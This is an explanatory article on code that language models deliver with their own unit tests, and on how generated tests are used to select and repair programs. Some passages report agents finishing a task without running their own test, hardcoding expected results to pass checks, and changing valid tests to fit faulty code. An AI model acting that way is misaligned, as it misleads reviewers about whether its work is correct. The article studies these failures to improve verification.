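# Code That Language Models Deliver Together With Their Own Unit Tests

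## What does it mean for a model to deliver code with its own tests?

Language models that write software often return unit tests with their code. A unit test is a small program that runs one part of the code on chosen inputs and checks the result. Programmers have long written such tests, partly to find mistakes and partly to catch later changes that break the code. A chat assistant may add a few tests beneath a function it writes. A coding agent, which is a language model that reads and edits a code repository and runs commands over many steps, can add them to the project's test files. When the same model or agent writes the code and the tests and delivers them together, the tests are *bundled tests*. Whoever receives the code has to decide whether to accept it, and a passing run of the bundled tests is often the most convenient evidence available.

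### The `__isnull` case

Django is a Python framework for building websites. Its `__isnull` filter selects database rows by whether a field is empty. For example, `filter(author__isnull=True)` finds the articles that have no author. In *Desired behaviour when passing a non boolean to filter*, a post to Django's developers, Ericson (2019) reported that the filter also accepted values other than True and False, and asked whether Django should reject them or treat them as true or false. He then opened a ticket, *Prevent using __isnull lookup with non-boolean value*, where he explained that a value such as 1 works in simple queries but fails silently in some that span two tables. Those queries need an outer join, which keeps rows that have no match in the other table, but Django uses an inner join, which drops them. Mariusz Felisiak, a Django maintainer, first declined to change anything. He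 then agreed that Django should raise an error, and sketched a check that the value is a boolean, `isinstance(self.rhs, bool)`.

The ticket later became a task in SWE-bench, a benchmark that sets agents to work on real issues from open-source projects. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, a study of how weaker models review stronger ones, print the full record of one attempt by an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent found the right place in the code and added this guard:

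```
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

It also added a regression test, meaning a test that guards against the return of a known fault:

```
with self.assertRaisesMessage(ValueError, msg):
    Season.objects.filter(pk__isnull=1).exists()
```

The guard looks right but still lets 1 through. In Python, `x in y` is true for a tuple when some element of `y` is the same object as `x` or equal to it, which is roughly how Furman (2015) proposed to word the documentation. Python's booleans are a kind of integer, and True equals 1, so `1 in (True, False)` is true and the guard raises nothing. In *"0 in [True,False]" returns True*, a thread on Python's mailing list, a human programmer also reports finding this behaviour confusing, even after switching to a different check.

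The guard refuses `'false'`, `'yes'` and 2, and wrongly accepts only non-boolean values that equal True or False, such as 1, 0 and 1.0. But in the ticket, Felisiak could imagine many people using 1 and 0 in place of booleans.

The line with `assertRaisesMessage` is the test's *assertion*, the statement that compares what the code did with what is expected. The *test oracle* is whatever supplies the expected result, whether a person, a specification, a reference program or a model's guess. Here the oracle was the agent's own understanding of the ticket, which was good on this point, since the test requires an error when the value is 1. Going by the printed code, the test and the guard contradict each other, and the test would have failed on the agent's own patch. Nobody found out, because when the agent tried to run the test, pytest, a common program for running Python tests, collected no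 tests, and the agent finished anyway.

The verdict came from a *hidden test*, which researchers use to decide whether code is correct and which the code's author never saw. SWE-bench uses *fail-to-pass tests*, which fail on the original code and should pass after a correct change. It also reruns older tests to see whether the change broke anything else. The fail-to-pass test for this ticket still failed with the agent's patch, so Guo and colleagues count the patch as defective.

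### How a test result can mislead

A *test suite* is a set of tests run together, and it passes if every test in it passes. A *false pass* occurs when a wrong program passes its test suite. The `__isnull` patch would have been a false pass if the agent had written 2 instead of 1, because the guard would have raised its error and the bundled test would have passed with the fault still there. The patch doesn't count as one because the test never ran.

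A *false alarm* is the opposite mistake, in which a correct program fails, and hidden tests can produce false alarms too. The copy of the official test that Debian distributes with Django 3.2 passes the value 1 to four different queries and succeeds only if each one produces a deprecation warning with a fixed wording, not an error. Felisiak chose a warning later in the ticket out of concern for existing users, so Django would warn in version 3.1 and start raising errors in 4.0. The ticket's description, however, asks for an error. If the benchmark uses the same test, a patch that used Felisiak's own `isinstance` check and raised a `ValueError`, as he first suggested, would fail it. The agent's patch is still wrong, because 1 produces neither an error nor a warning, but failing this hidden test would not have been enough to show that.

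Other Django tasks have the same weakness. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes a patch that passes Python its command-line options as separate items in a list. Python treats these like the combined form (`-Xutf8`), but the official test accepts only the combined form. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a test for the retirement of an old template filter that checks for an exact warning message, which the task description never gave. In research on generated code, "correct" nearly always means "passes the hidden tests", so some programs counted as wrong are fine.

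Researchers can also grade a suite separately from any one verdict, by its coverage or its mutation score. Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. The mutation score is the share of small deliberate faults that make at least one test fail, not counting faults that don't change the program's behaviour.

### Four orders of work

The agent in the Django case wrote its guard and its test in one session, while it could see the code. Other arrangements differ in how an error in the program can get into the tests.

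A model may write the code first and derive the tests from it. This helps because a tester who can read `not in (True, False)` and knows Python well will think of trying 1. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose a scheme for checking software built by agents in which a separate verifier first fixes a set of tests from the specification alone, then reads the code and aims additional tests at it. A model that starts from the code risks taking its expected results from what the program does. Asked to test the faulty guard, it could run the query with 1, see no error, and write an assertion that no error should appear. That test would then fail if someone fixed the guard.

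Test-driven development reverses this order. The programmer first writes a failing test, then writes code that makes it pass. *Issue2Test* (2025) automates the first step. A language model analyses the reported issue, drafts a test, and revises it after each run until the test fails for the reason given in the issue. The reason matters because a test with a misspelled import also fails, but that failure is unrelated to the issue. For `__isnull`, the test should fail because Django accepted 1 without an error or warning. Writing the tests first keeps the code from influencing them, but the code can then be written just to pass them. The work ends once any program passes, and Sion and April point out that far more programs pass a finite suite than satisfy the specification behind it. For example, the agent's guard would have passed a suite that tried only `'false'`.

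In a third arrangement, the code and the tests are generated independently from the same request. CodeT, a method for choosing among many candidate programs, ranks them by their agreement with generated tests, and AgentCoder has a separate agent design the tests. The tests can still repeat an error in the program, but only if the tester makes the same mistake without having seen the program. Such shared mistakes are plausible because the programmer and the tester may both misread the same ambiguous sentence in the request, and if they run on the same underlying model, they share its training data and biases, as Sion and April note.

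Finally, the model can show the tests to the user and ask for approval, ideally before it writes the code. A user who saw a test that expects a `ValueError` when 1 is passed could have replied that Django should warn people first, which would have settled the question that the ticket's description left open. Sion and April suggest something similar, a "Verification Contract" that lists what the builder must demonstrate and that a human approves before any implementation exists. Their sample contract for a document service splits the rule that users may read only their own documents into separate claims, one of which is that the service refuses an expired login token. It also lists an open question, whether an administrator may read everything. The contract consists of claims in prose and the kinds of evidence they need, so a user who approves it has not yet approved any test. Either form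 of approval takes the user time and helps only as far as the user understands what the model is proposing.

Agents also mix these orders, for instance by writing a test, then the code, then editing the test when it fails. The finished files look much the same regardless of the order, so readers usually cannot tell from the files alone how the tests were written.

### Two hopes and a worry

One hope for bundled tests is that they give the reviewer something to run. A reviewer who only reads the code has to know that Python's `in` compares by equality and that True equals 1 to find the Django fault. A reviewer can find it without that knowledge by running the agent's test, though this requires a working test environment.

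Tests might also show how the model understood the request. The phrase "non-boolean values" is abstract, but a test that expects `pk__isnull=1` to raise a `ValueError` shows specifically how the model interpreted it. Ericson's original question to the developers had two possible answers. Adam Johnson preferred to treat 1 as true, which the project later rejected. An agent that read the request Johnson's way would have converted the value to a boolean and written a test that 1 behaves like True. Someone who knew what the maintainers wanted could spot the misunderstanding faster in that test than in the code.

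But the same package would also pass its own test. Sion and April describe the problem in terms of a builder that forms an interpretation Ŝ of the specification S and writes both the program and the tests from Ŝ. If Ŝ differs from S, the program and the tests can be consistent with each other but not with S, and running the tests, however often, will not reveal this. A builder with the right interpretation can still leave gaps in the tests, because it tests only the cases it thought of. These problems also arise when people write the code. Programmers have long been advised not to test their own programs, and standards for critical software require some independence between the people who build it and the people who verify it.

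Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Position*, a paper arguing for coding agents designed around their users, that when a model produces both code and tests, the tests no longer serve as independent evidence. The user must now check whether the tests capture the intent as well as checking the code. They call this "a lateral shift, not reduction, in cognitive load". They do value tests that encode a requirement once so that nobody has to verify it again. Lack of independence is also a matter of degree. The Django agent wrote both the guard and the test, but the two were still inconsistent in a way that would have exposed the fault.

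### The weaker reviewer

How much this matters depends on who judges the code. A *weaker reviewer* is a person or model that must accept or reject code but is less able at the task than the code's author. It could be a junior developer, a scientist who needs a script, or a small, cheap model that checks the output of a large one. Guo and colleagues call a model "weak" if it comes from an earlier or smaller tier than the agent under review. They add that the label describes only the tier, and they don't claim to have measured which model is more capable. Wang and colleagues observe that experienced developers prefer to inspect the implementation, while novices may rely on plain-language explanations and on results they can see.

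Such a reviewer can accept a defective change or reject an acceptable one, so researchers report two rates. *Catch* is the share of defective changes the reviewer rejects, and *over-rejection* is the share of acceptable changes the reviewer rejects. The two rates need to be read together, because a reviewer who rejects everything has perfect catch.

A weaker reviewer will have difficulty finding a fault by reasoning about the code, so it needs evidence it can check. Guo and colleagues distinguish *testimony*, which is the agent's own account of its work, including any test output it reports, from evidence backed by a check that the reviewing side ran itself. A bundled test is testimony when it is only text in the patch or a line in the agent's summary claiming that the tests pass. Once someone other than the agent runs it, the result is a fact about the code. Proof-carrying code, a technique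 from the 1990s, used the same general idea before language models, with the untrusted producer of a program attaching a proof that the recipient's machine can check. The recipient decides what that proof has to establish, whereas the author of a bundled test decides what the test has to establish, so the reviewer still has to ask whether it is the right test.

Guo and colleagues gave the Django patch to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and took five votes on whether to accept it. With only the issue and the patch, all five votes were to accept. When the model also had the result of the official test, which had failed, all five were to reject. Reviewers don't have that official result outside a benchmark, but the patch included the agent's own test, which would also have failed if it had been run properly.

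## How can generated tests pick the best of many generated programs?

Language models choose each word partly at random, so sending the same request a hundred times yields many different programs. Generated tests can be used to choose which program to hand over, before any reviewer sees the code. A model's *pass@1* is the share of problems it solves when it submits one program for each. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 had a pass@1 of 47.0%. When it wrote 100 programs per problem, at least one was correct for 92.1% of the problems. Always picking a correct program when there was one would therefore raise pass@1 to 92.1% without changing the model.

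### Dual execution agreement

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, reported both figures and proposed a selector, CodeT, that needs no tests from people. It has six steps:

1. Sample many programs from the request (100 per problem on HumanEval).
2. Sample tests from the same model without showing it any program. The prompt contains the function's name and description, an empty body, a comment that asks for a check of correctness, and the word `assert`. The model continues with inputs and expected outputs.
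3. Run every program on every test.
4. Group the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
5. Score each group as the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass.
6. Submit any program from the group with the highest score.

This rule is *dual execution agreement*: a program gains both from passing tests and from having other programs that pass the same ones.

The paper illustrates it with the request "return the square of a number". Programs 1 and 2 pass tests 1, 2 and 3, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. Program 3 passes tests 2, 3, 4 and 5 and scores 1 × 4 = 4, so CodeT submits program 1 or 2. This could happen if programs 1 and 2 squared the number and program 3 doubled it. Tests 2 and 3 might use the inputs 0 and 2, where squaring and doubling give the same result. Test 1 might correctly expect 9 for the input 3, while test 4 wrongly expects 6 for the same input and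 test 5 wrongly expects 2 for the input 1. The doubling program would then pass more tests than either correct program, so a rule that only counted passed tests would choose it.

In their experiments, Chen, Zhang and colleagues replaced the number of programs with its square root, because they considered passing more tests better evidence than having more programs that agree. This can change which group ranks first, as it does for a HumanEval problem that asks for a string without its vowels. A group of 31 correct programs passed 170 tests, and a group of 41 programs that didn't handle capital letters passed 147. Multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests puts the wrong group ahead, 6,027 to 5,270. With the square root, the correct group is narrowly ahead, by about 947 to 941.

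CodeT ranks groups of programs by both their size and the number of tests they pass, which works better than using either count alone. With code-davinci-002 on HumanEval, pass@1 was 55.9% using size alone, 58.4% using tests passed alone, and 65.8% using both. With the weaker code-cushman-001, using tests passed alone gave 29.9%, worse than the 33.5% from generating a single program with no selection.

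### How a shared mistake wins the vote

CodeT assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs are so varied that two of them rarely pass the same tests by chance. *UCoder* (2025), a method for improving code models without labelled data, also relies on the second assumption, which it states as "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse".

That is often reasonable, since there are usually many ways to get a problem wrong. It fails when one mistake is much more tempting than the rest. Suppose the request is to round a positive number to the nearest whole number, with halves going up. Python's built-in `round` looks like the obvious tool, but it sends halves to the nearest even number, so `round(4.5)` is 4. Ten programs and five tests might come out like this:

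| Program | Copies | 1.2 → 1 | 1.8 → 2 | 2.5 → 3 | 0.5 → 0 | 4.5 → 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `round(x)` | 6 | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| `floor(x + 0.5)` | 3 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| `int(x)` | 1 | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | 1 × 3 = 3 |

Only `floor(x + 0.5)` is correct. The last two tests are wrong because the request requires 1 and 5. They contain the same mistake as the six programs that use `round`, and that group scores much higher than the correct one, with or without the square root. This can happen even if the model sampled every program and every test separately.

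On some HumanEval problems, wrong programs ranked above correct ones. One problem asks for the smallest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list, and 16 wrong programs that passed 102 tests ranked above 7 correct ones that passed 96. Another asks whether a string's length is prime. There, 20 programs that treated 1 as prime ranked above 9 correct ones, even though the correct ones passed more tests (222 against 205).

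With code-cushman-001, CodeT picked an incorrect program for 53 of the 164 problems even though the model had written at least one correct one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues reviewed these cases by hand and attributed 20% of them to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, untested corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem.

### What drove the gains in 2022

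CodeT raised code-davinci-002's pass@1 on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%, and on MBPP, a set of crowd-sourced Python problems, from 58.1% to 67.7%. On the harder competition problems in CodeContests, pass@1 rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%, although the model found a correct program for 13.9% of the problems when it wrote 1,000 programs for each. Code-davinci-002 is far behind current models, so the absolute scores are dated, but the paper's analysis of why the method worked has held up better.

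The results depended heavily on the quality of the tests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues kept the same programs from weaker models but replaced those models' tests with ones written by code-davinci-002. This raised the score of the open model CodeGen from 36.7% to 47.7% on HumanEval, and that of InCoder, another open model, from 34.4% to 50.3% on MBPP.

Coverage probably does not explain why some models gained more from CodeT than others. InCoder's own HumanEval tests executed 94.0% of the statements in the reference solutions, almost as much as code-davinci-002's 95.7%. The weakness was in the tests' expected results. In the paper, a test is "toxic" if the reference solution fails it but some generated program passes it, as with the test that expects 4 for 4.5. Models that wrote more accurate tests also wrote fewer toxic ones and gained more from CodeT.

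The number of tests mattered less. CodeT normally used up to 500 tests per problem, so testing 100 programs took tens of thousands of short runs. With only ten tests per problem, code-davinci-002 still scored 56.5% on HumanEval, achieving about half of the improvement it got with the full set.

One real example sometimes helped more than all the generated tests. In a variant of the experiment, each problem came with one real input and output. On CodeContests, discarding the programs that failed this example and choosing at random among the rest solved 9.9% of the problems. CodeT without that filter solved 3.2%, and the two together solved 9.6%. The generated tests did help on the easiest problems in APPS, a collection from coding websites, where the filter alone solved 43.6%, CodeT alone 47.3%, and the two together 49.6%. Later systems have tried to get more trustworthy tests. TiCoder, for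 instance, asks the user to approve them, and CodeRM trains a model to write them.

### The best rule for a given table of results

CodeT's formula is a rule of thumb. In *B4*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024) worked out the best rule for choosing a program when the only information available is which programs passed which tests.

This approach treats the correctness of every program and every test as unknown. An assignment labels each one right or wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an assignment given the table of results is proportional to the probability of the table if the assignment were true, multiplied by the probability of the assignment before anyone ran the tests. The best rule picks the most probable assignment.

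There are 2^(N+M) ways to label N programs and M tests as correct or incorrect, but most are impossible. All correct programs must pass the same tests, and a test is correct exactly when the correct programs pass it. If programs that pass the same tests must also get the same label, only one hypothesis remains for each group of such programs, namely that the group's programs and the tests they pass are correct and all other programs and tests are incorrect.

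The probability of the table under a hypothesis depends on four unknown quantities: the share of programs that are correct, the share of tests that are correct, and the rates at which wrong programs pass correct tests and wrong tests. Chen, Hong and colleagues measured these pass rates for five models on HumanEval. The rate for correct tests varied widely across problems. The rate for wrong tests was mostly close to zero, since a wrong program passes a wrong test only if its error happens to match the test's.

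The method, B4, averages over all possible values of these four rates, giving more weight to the plausible ones. Each average comes out as a Beta function, B(a, b), which is the integral of t^(a−1)(1−t)^(b−1) for t from 0 to 1. Four Beta functions give the method its name and each group its score:

```
score = B(n1 + 1, m1 - n1 + 1) * B(n0 + 1, m0 - n0 + β)
      * B(nx + α, N - nx + 1)  * B(ny + α, M - ny + 1)
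```

Here `nx` is the number of programs in the group and `ny` is the number of tests they pass. The programs outside the group passed `n1` of their `m1` runs on those tests and `n0` of their `m0` runs on the other tests. A large α favours large groups, much as CodeT does. A large β penalizes any hypothesis under which wrong programs often pass wrong tests, and CodeT has no equivalent of β.

The paper's worked example has the same pattern as the squaring example, plus a fourth program that passes only tests 3 and 4. CodeT gives the three groups scores of 6, 4 and 2. For the group of two programs, the other programs pass 3 of 6 runs on its tests and 3 of 4 runs on the remaining tests. With α and β both set to 10, B4 gives this group a score of 1.20 × 10⁻¹², while the others score 1.15 × 10⁻¹³ and 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁵. Both rules choose the same group, but its B4 score is about ten times the runner-up's.

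The same analysis shows that the simpler rule of choosing the program that passes the most tests becomes reliable as the number of correct tests grows, but unreliable as the number of wrong programs grows, because each additional wrong program could pass as many tests as the correct ones. On the HumanEval problems where the choice mattered, this rule scored 28.6% with CodeGen, worse than the 32.5% from picking a program at random.

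Sampling more programs makes CodeT more reliable if enough of them are correct. As the number of programs grows, each group's share of the total settles at a fixed value, so CodeT will almost certainly choose the group with the largest product of share and tests passed. The chance of error approaches zero if that group is correct and one if it is wrong. In the rounding example, the products are 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for `round` and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for the correct program, so sampling more programs would make CodeT more likely to choose `round`, which is wrong.

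Chen, Hong and colleagues compared B4 with CodeT on HumanEval and MBPP using Codex (code-davinci-002), CodeGen, StarCoder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, and on APPS using Codex only. They left out problems for which all or none of the programs were correct. On the rest, B4 improved on CodeT by an average of 6.1% to 7.5%, depending on B4's settings, and by 10.1% to 12.0% on problems where fewer than half of the programs were correct.

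These relative gains look smaller in percentage points. The largest, 50%, was a rise from 16.0% to 24.0% on competition problems in APPS. With Codex on HumanEval, the best settings raised the result from 71.7% to 73.1%, and with DeepSeek-Coder two of the three settings did slightly worse than CodeT. Gains over a whole benchmark would be smaller still, since no selector can change the result on the problems left out of the comparison. B4 adds negligible computing time. For 400 programs and 400 tests, it took 588 milliseconds and CodeT took 455, not counting the time to generate or run the programs and tests.

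B4 does not correct shared mistakes, and can even make the selector favor them more strongly. In the rounding example, with α and β at 10, it scores the wrong `round` group nearly ten million times as high as the correct one. If the correct group is right, then all seven wrong programs passed both wrong tests, and B4 assigns that an extremely low probability. Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when a model misreads a problem, but think the assumption does more good than harm.

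### Comparing programs without generated tests

Many generated tests do little to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones. *ACES* (2026), a study of how much weight each generated test should get, paired correct programs with wrong ones and compared their results on each test. On HumanEval, only the correct program passed in 22.6% of cases, only the wrong one passed in 5.3%, and both got the same result in 72.2%. On MBPP, only the wrong program passed in 10.2% of cases.

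Some selectors therefore write additional tests aimed at the leading candidates. *Rule2DRC* (2026), a benchmark for scripts that check chip layouts, adapts two such selectors, S* and CodeMonkeys. S* groups programs by their test results, generates more inputs to split the groups, and has a language model make the final choice. CodeMonkeys repeatedly edits one test while choosing among the top three programs.

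A more direct approach is to search for inputs on which two programs differ. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for many inputs at once and records the conditions for each path through the code. The method first discards every program that fails the examples in the problem statement. A solver then looks for an input that makes two of the remaining programs behave differently. If it finds none within a time limit, the method groups them together. It then submits a program from the largest group.

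In one contest problem, all ten programs passed the printed examples. The solver then found that for the list [0, 0, −1], one program returned 0 and another returned 1. The search ended with four groups of programs, and all seven in the largest group were correct.

Cho and colleagues compared this method with CodeT on seven open models of 4 to 20 billion parameters, among them Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They used HumanEval+, which adds more hidden tests to HumanEval, and 438 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Averaging their results over the seven models, with ten programs per problem, gives:

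| Selection among ten programs | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% |
| Symbolic partitioning without the example filter | 78.1% | 60.7% |
| Symbolic partitioning | 82.6% | 64.7% |
| Perfect choice | 87.3% | 70.4% |

Symbolic partitioning beats CodeT only with the filter, and does slightly worse without it. CodeT had no such filter in this comparison, so a fairer test would give both methods the same examples. The result also fits the 2022 finding that one genuine example could beat many generated tests. The printed examples come from the problem's author, so they are unlikely to repeat the model's misreading. On LiveCodeBench, removing the filter raised the number of cases in which the largest group was mostly wrong from 78 to 151. Grouping programs more precisely by behavior doesn't help when most of them make the same mistake.

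CodeT improved these newer models' results unevenly. On LiveCodeBench, it raised the score of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning from 73.3% to 83.4%, but raised Qwen3-14B's only from 83.0% to 83.2%. Always picking the best program would have given Qwen3-14B 92.2%.

Symbolic partitioning needs no further calls to a language model. With ten programs per problem, it took an average of 21 minutes on an ordinary desktop processor for all of HumanEval+ and 43 minutes for the LiveCodeBench problems. Generating the tests for CodeT took an average of 3.1 hours for HumanEval+ and 11.4 hours for LiveCodeBench on an H100, an expensive graphics processor used for AI.

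The gap in running time is smaller than it looks. CodeT's average on HumanEval+ is high mainly because two Qwen3 models took about 9 and 11 hours, while the other five took between 14 and 50 minutes. On LiveCodeBench, symbolic analysis takes about nine hours per model in total, so the 43-minute figure depends on running many comparisons in parallel. Symbolic partitioning also needs more computing time as the number of programs grows, while CodeT can reuse the same tests. It applies to fewer problems than CodeT, too, because the current version works only on Python functions and had to leave out the 611 LiveCodeBench problems that read raw text input.

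### Using the programs to choose the tests

If agreement can identify a good program, that program can help identify good tests. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) built ConVerTest on this idea in *Consistency Meets Verification*. The system is meant for cases such as test-driven development, where no trusted program exists yet.

ConVerTest first has a model write test outlines that contain inputs but no expected results. The model completes each outline several times, and the most common completion becomes the test. Separately, the model drafts a program, writes questions that probe the draft, answers them, and revises the program if it finds a problem. After repeating this to get several programs, ConVerTest runs all of them on all the tests and applies CodeT's rule with the square root. It takes a program from the top group as its reference and keeps only the tests that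 this program passes.

The trials used a 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model, GPT-5-mini and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The benchmarks were BigCodeBench-Hard, whose tasks involve many software libraries, and LBPP, a set of 161 Python problems written to avoid overlap with older benchmarks. Taherkhani and colleagues call a test valid if the benchmark's real solution passes it. The filter raised the share of valid tests from 51–77%, depending on the model and benchmark, to 84–91%. The largest gain was for Gemma on BigCodeBench-Hard, from 51% to 90%. The filter kept 89–96% of the valid tests, and coverage and mutation score fell by at most two percentage points.

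The agreement filter removes many invalid tests even without the more careful generation. When Gemma wrote each LBPP test in one go, 38% were valid. Filtering these tests with unrevised programs raised the figure to 76%. But the filtered tests covered only 53% of lines, compared with 74% for the full system, so the careful generation mainly helped preserve a wider range of useful tests. The repeated sampling and checking takes extra computing, which Taherkhani and colleagues acknowledge as a possible obstacle but do not measure.

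They also examined 100 invalid tests and found that 28 expected behaviour nobody had requested. They argue that a carefully written program will probably fail such a test, so the filter will remove the test. This works only if the program doesn't make the same unrequested assumption. In the rounding example, the filter would take `round` as its reference, keep the two wrong tests, and discard the one that expects 3 for 2.5, the only test that exposes the fault.

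If a system discards the tests that its reference program fails and delivers the rest with that program, every delivered test will pass. This limits what a user can conclude from the passing tests.

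## Does writing tests while coding lead to better programs?

In *test-driven generation*, the tests come before the program and guide the model as it writes, so they can improve the program instead of only helping to choose among finished ones. A person supplies the tests, or the model writes them from the request. The model then writes a program and a tool runs the tests. If a test fails, the tool adds the input, the expected and actual results and any error message to the model's prompt, and the model revises the program. This repeats until the tests pass or the model runs out of attempts.

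Tests can help before any code exists by adding detail to the request, and they can later expose faults in the code. Tests written by a person may give the model information it didn't have. But a model bases the expected results in its own tests on the same understanding of the request as its code, so only running the program adds new information. Evidence that human-written tests improve a model's code therefore doesn't show that the model's own tests would.

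### When people write the tests

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes*, tried the method on 100 Python classes containing 412 methods. The model received an outline of each class and, for most methods, about four public tests. It planned an order that put each method after the ones it calls, then wrote the methods one at a time. When a method failed its public tests, the model diagnosed the failure and patched the code, up to three times. The team used separate private tests to check whether the class was correct.

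All eight models did better with test-driven generation than with their best method of direct generation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B improved the most, from 45% to 71% of classes fully correct, and Gemini 3 Flash the least, from 59% to 71%. The models made only 0.06 to 0.62 repairs per method on average, so much of the gain probably came from reading the tests beforehand. But test-driven generation also included planning the order of the methods and allowed repairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tests.

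Agents differ greatly in how well they use the tests they receive. In *TDFlow*, Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) gave five systems running on GPT-4.1 the official tests for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues. The share of issues solved ranged from 47.8% for OpenHands, a general coding agent, to 88.8% for their own system, TDFlow. In TDFlow, one sub-agent reads the code and proposes a patch. Other sub-agents each investigate one failing test and write a report, which the first sub-agent uses for its next proposal.

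### When the model writes its own tests

Han and colleagues also ran TDFlow on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people had confirmed could be solved from their descriptions. It solved 94.3% of them with the official tests and 68.0% with tests written by Claude 4 Sonnet (the paper's introduction gives 69.8%). The average cost per issue was $1.01 with the official tests and $4.12 with Claude's.

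Part of this gap comes from the grading. The official tests that guided TDFlow also graded it, so the 94.3% mostly measures how often it could satisfy tests it had already seen. Three engineers looked for patches that passed by cheating, such as by hardcoding expected results, and found only seven in 800 runs on the two benchmarks. But even without cheating, TDFlow benefits from seeing exactly which behaviour will be checked.

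The quality of the generated tests seems to explain much of the rest. TDFlow solved 93.3% of the issues for which every generated test failed before the official fix and passed after it. Han and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter who writes the tests as long as the tests reproduce the bug. They may be right, but issues for which a model can write good tests are probably also easier to fix.

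A wrong test can make a correct program worse, because the model may change the program to satisfy it. This matters most on easy problems, where most programs are already correct. Suppose one test suite in five contains a wrong expected result, and every correct program tested with such a suite fails. If 90 of 100 programs are correct, 18 of them will fail, while the tests can catch at most ten faulty programs. If only 40 are correct, eight of them will fail, and the tests can catch up to 60 faulty programs.

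*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern. With trusted tests, two rounds of debugging raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 77.0% to 86.0% on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more hidden tests. When models checked their programs' outputs against tests they had written themselves, debugging worked poorly on basic problems but showed some promise on contest problems. The paper attributes the difference to errors in the self-written tests. Another method showed the model the values of variables as the program ran, without using expected results, and gave promising improvements on both kinds of problem.

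Thinking up tests may also help a model understand the request, even before any code runs. *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) measured this by prompting models to write tests before the final program. On 224 LiveCodeBench problems, removing that instruction lowered pass@1 by 1.65 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, 0.58 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.03 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model. These differences amount to one to four problems and could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini also ran at its minimal reasoning setting, so writing tests may have replaced some of the reasoning it would otherwise have done.

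Yu and colleagues found larger gains when the model could run its tests and revise both the tests and the code. The task was to fill in 455 missing functions in eight Python projects, with each project's own tests hidden for grading:

| Method | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3 coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the function directly | 68.4% | 73.6% | 53.0% |
| Best result from any partial version | 72.1% | 81.5% | 57.4% |
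| Write tests first, then revise tests and code | 78.2% | 90.8% | 59.3% |

In one partial version of the method, the model could revise its code but not its tests, and in another it reviewed its code repeatedly without any tests. Neither performed as well as the full method, which suggests that a model needs to be able to correct its tests. TDFlow doesn't allow this, which Han and colleagues give as the main reason it trails other leading systems when it has to use generated tests.

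Letting a model edit its tests is also risky, because it can change a valid test to fit faulty code. Yu and colleagues report that this mistake and its opposite, changing correct code to fit a wrong test, together made up less than 10% of failures. Most of the wrong functions passed the agent's own tests.

Results from other agents are mixed. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) compared ways of building web applications on 20 tasks, using the model MiniMax M3. The agent scored higher on average with each test-driven method than without one. But in other parts of the study, wrong test verdicts led the agent to make unnecessary repairs and use up its attempts before it reached the real defects.

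*TDAD* (2026) reports that telling an agent to write tests first, without saying which existing tests its change might affect, raised the rate of regressions to 9.94% on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. A regression is an older test that passed before the change and fails after it. The study's remedy is to tell the agent which existing tests to check.

### What 5,000 agent runs show

Agents also write tests without any test-driven procedure. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied this habit in 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. All of the runs used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that gives a model a command line. Its standard prompt advises the model to test edge cases but leaves the details to the model. The first 3,000 runs, one per issue for each of six models, used this prompt:

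| Model | Issues where it wrote test files | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it solved nearly as many issues as the top model. The count of test files includes only new Python files with typical test names like `test_fix.py`, so GPT-5.2 may have tested its patches in other ways, such as running existing tests or typing quick checks on the command line.

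Many of the test files served more to show what the code produced than to check whether it was correct. The files from the five models that wrote enough of them to analyse contained 44,196 statements that print a value produced by the program and 8,796 assertions, a ratio of about five to one. For each model, between 70% and 78% of the prints showed concrete values, such as a function's result or an object's field. Just over half of the assertions required an exact value.

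Printing a value can be useful because it doesn't require knowing the correct result in advance. In one Django issue, an agent had to handle files ending in `.Z` and wrongly assumed that Python calls their encoding "Z". An assertion based on that assumption would have repeated the mistake. Printing what Python's `mimetypes.guess_type` returns for such a file would have shown the real name, "compress".

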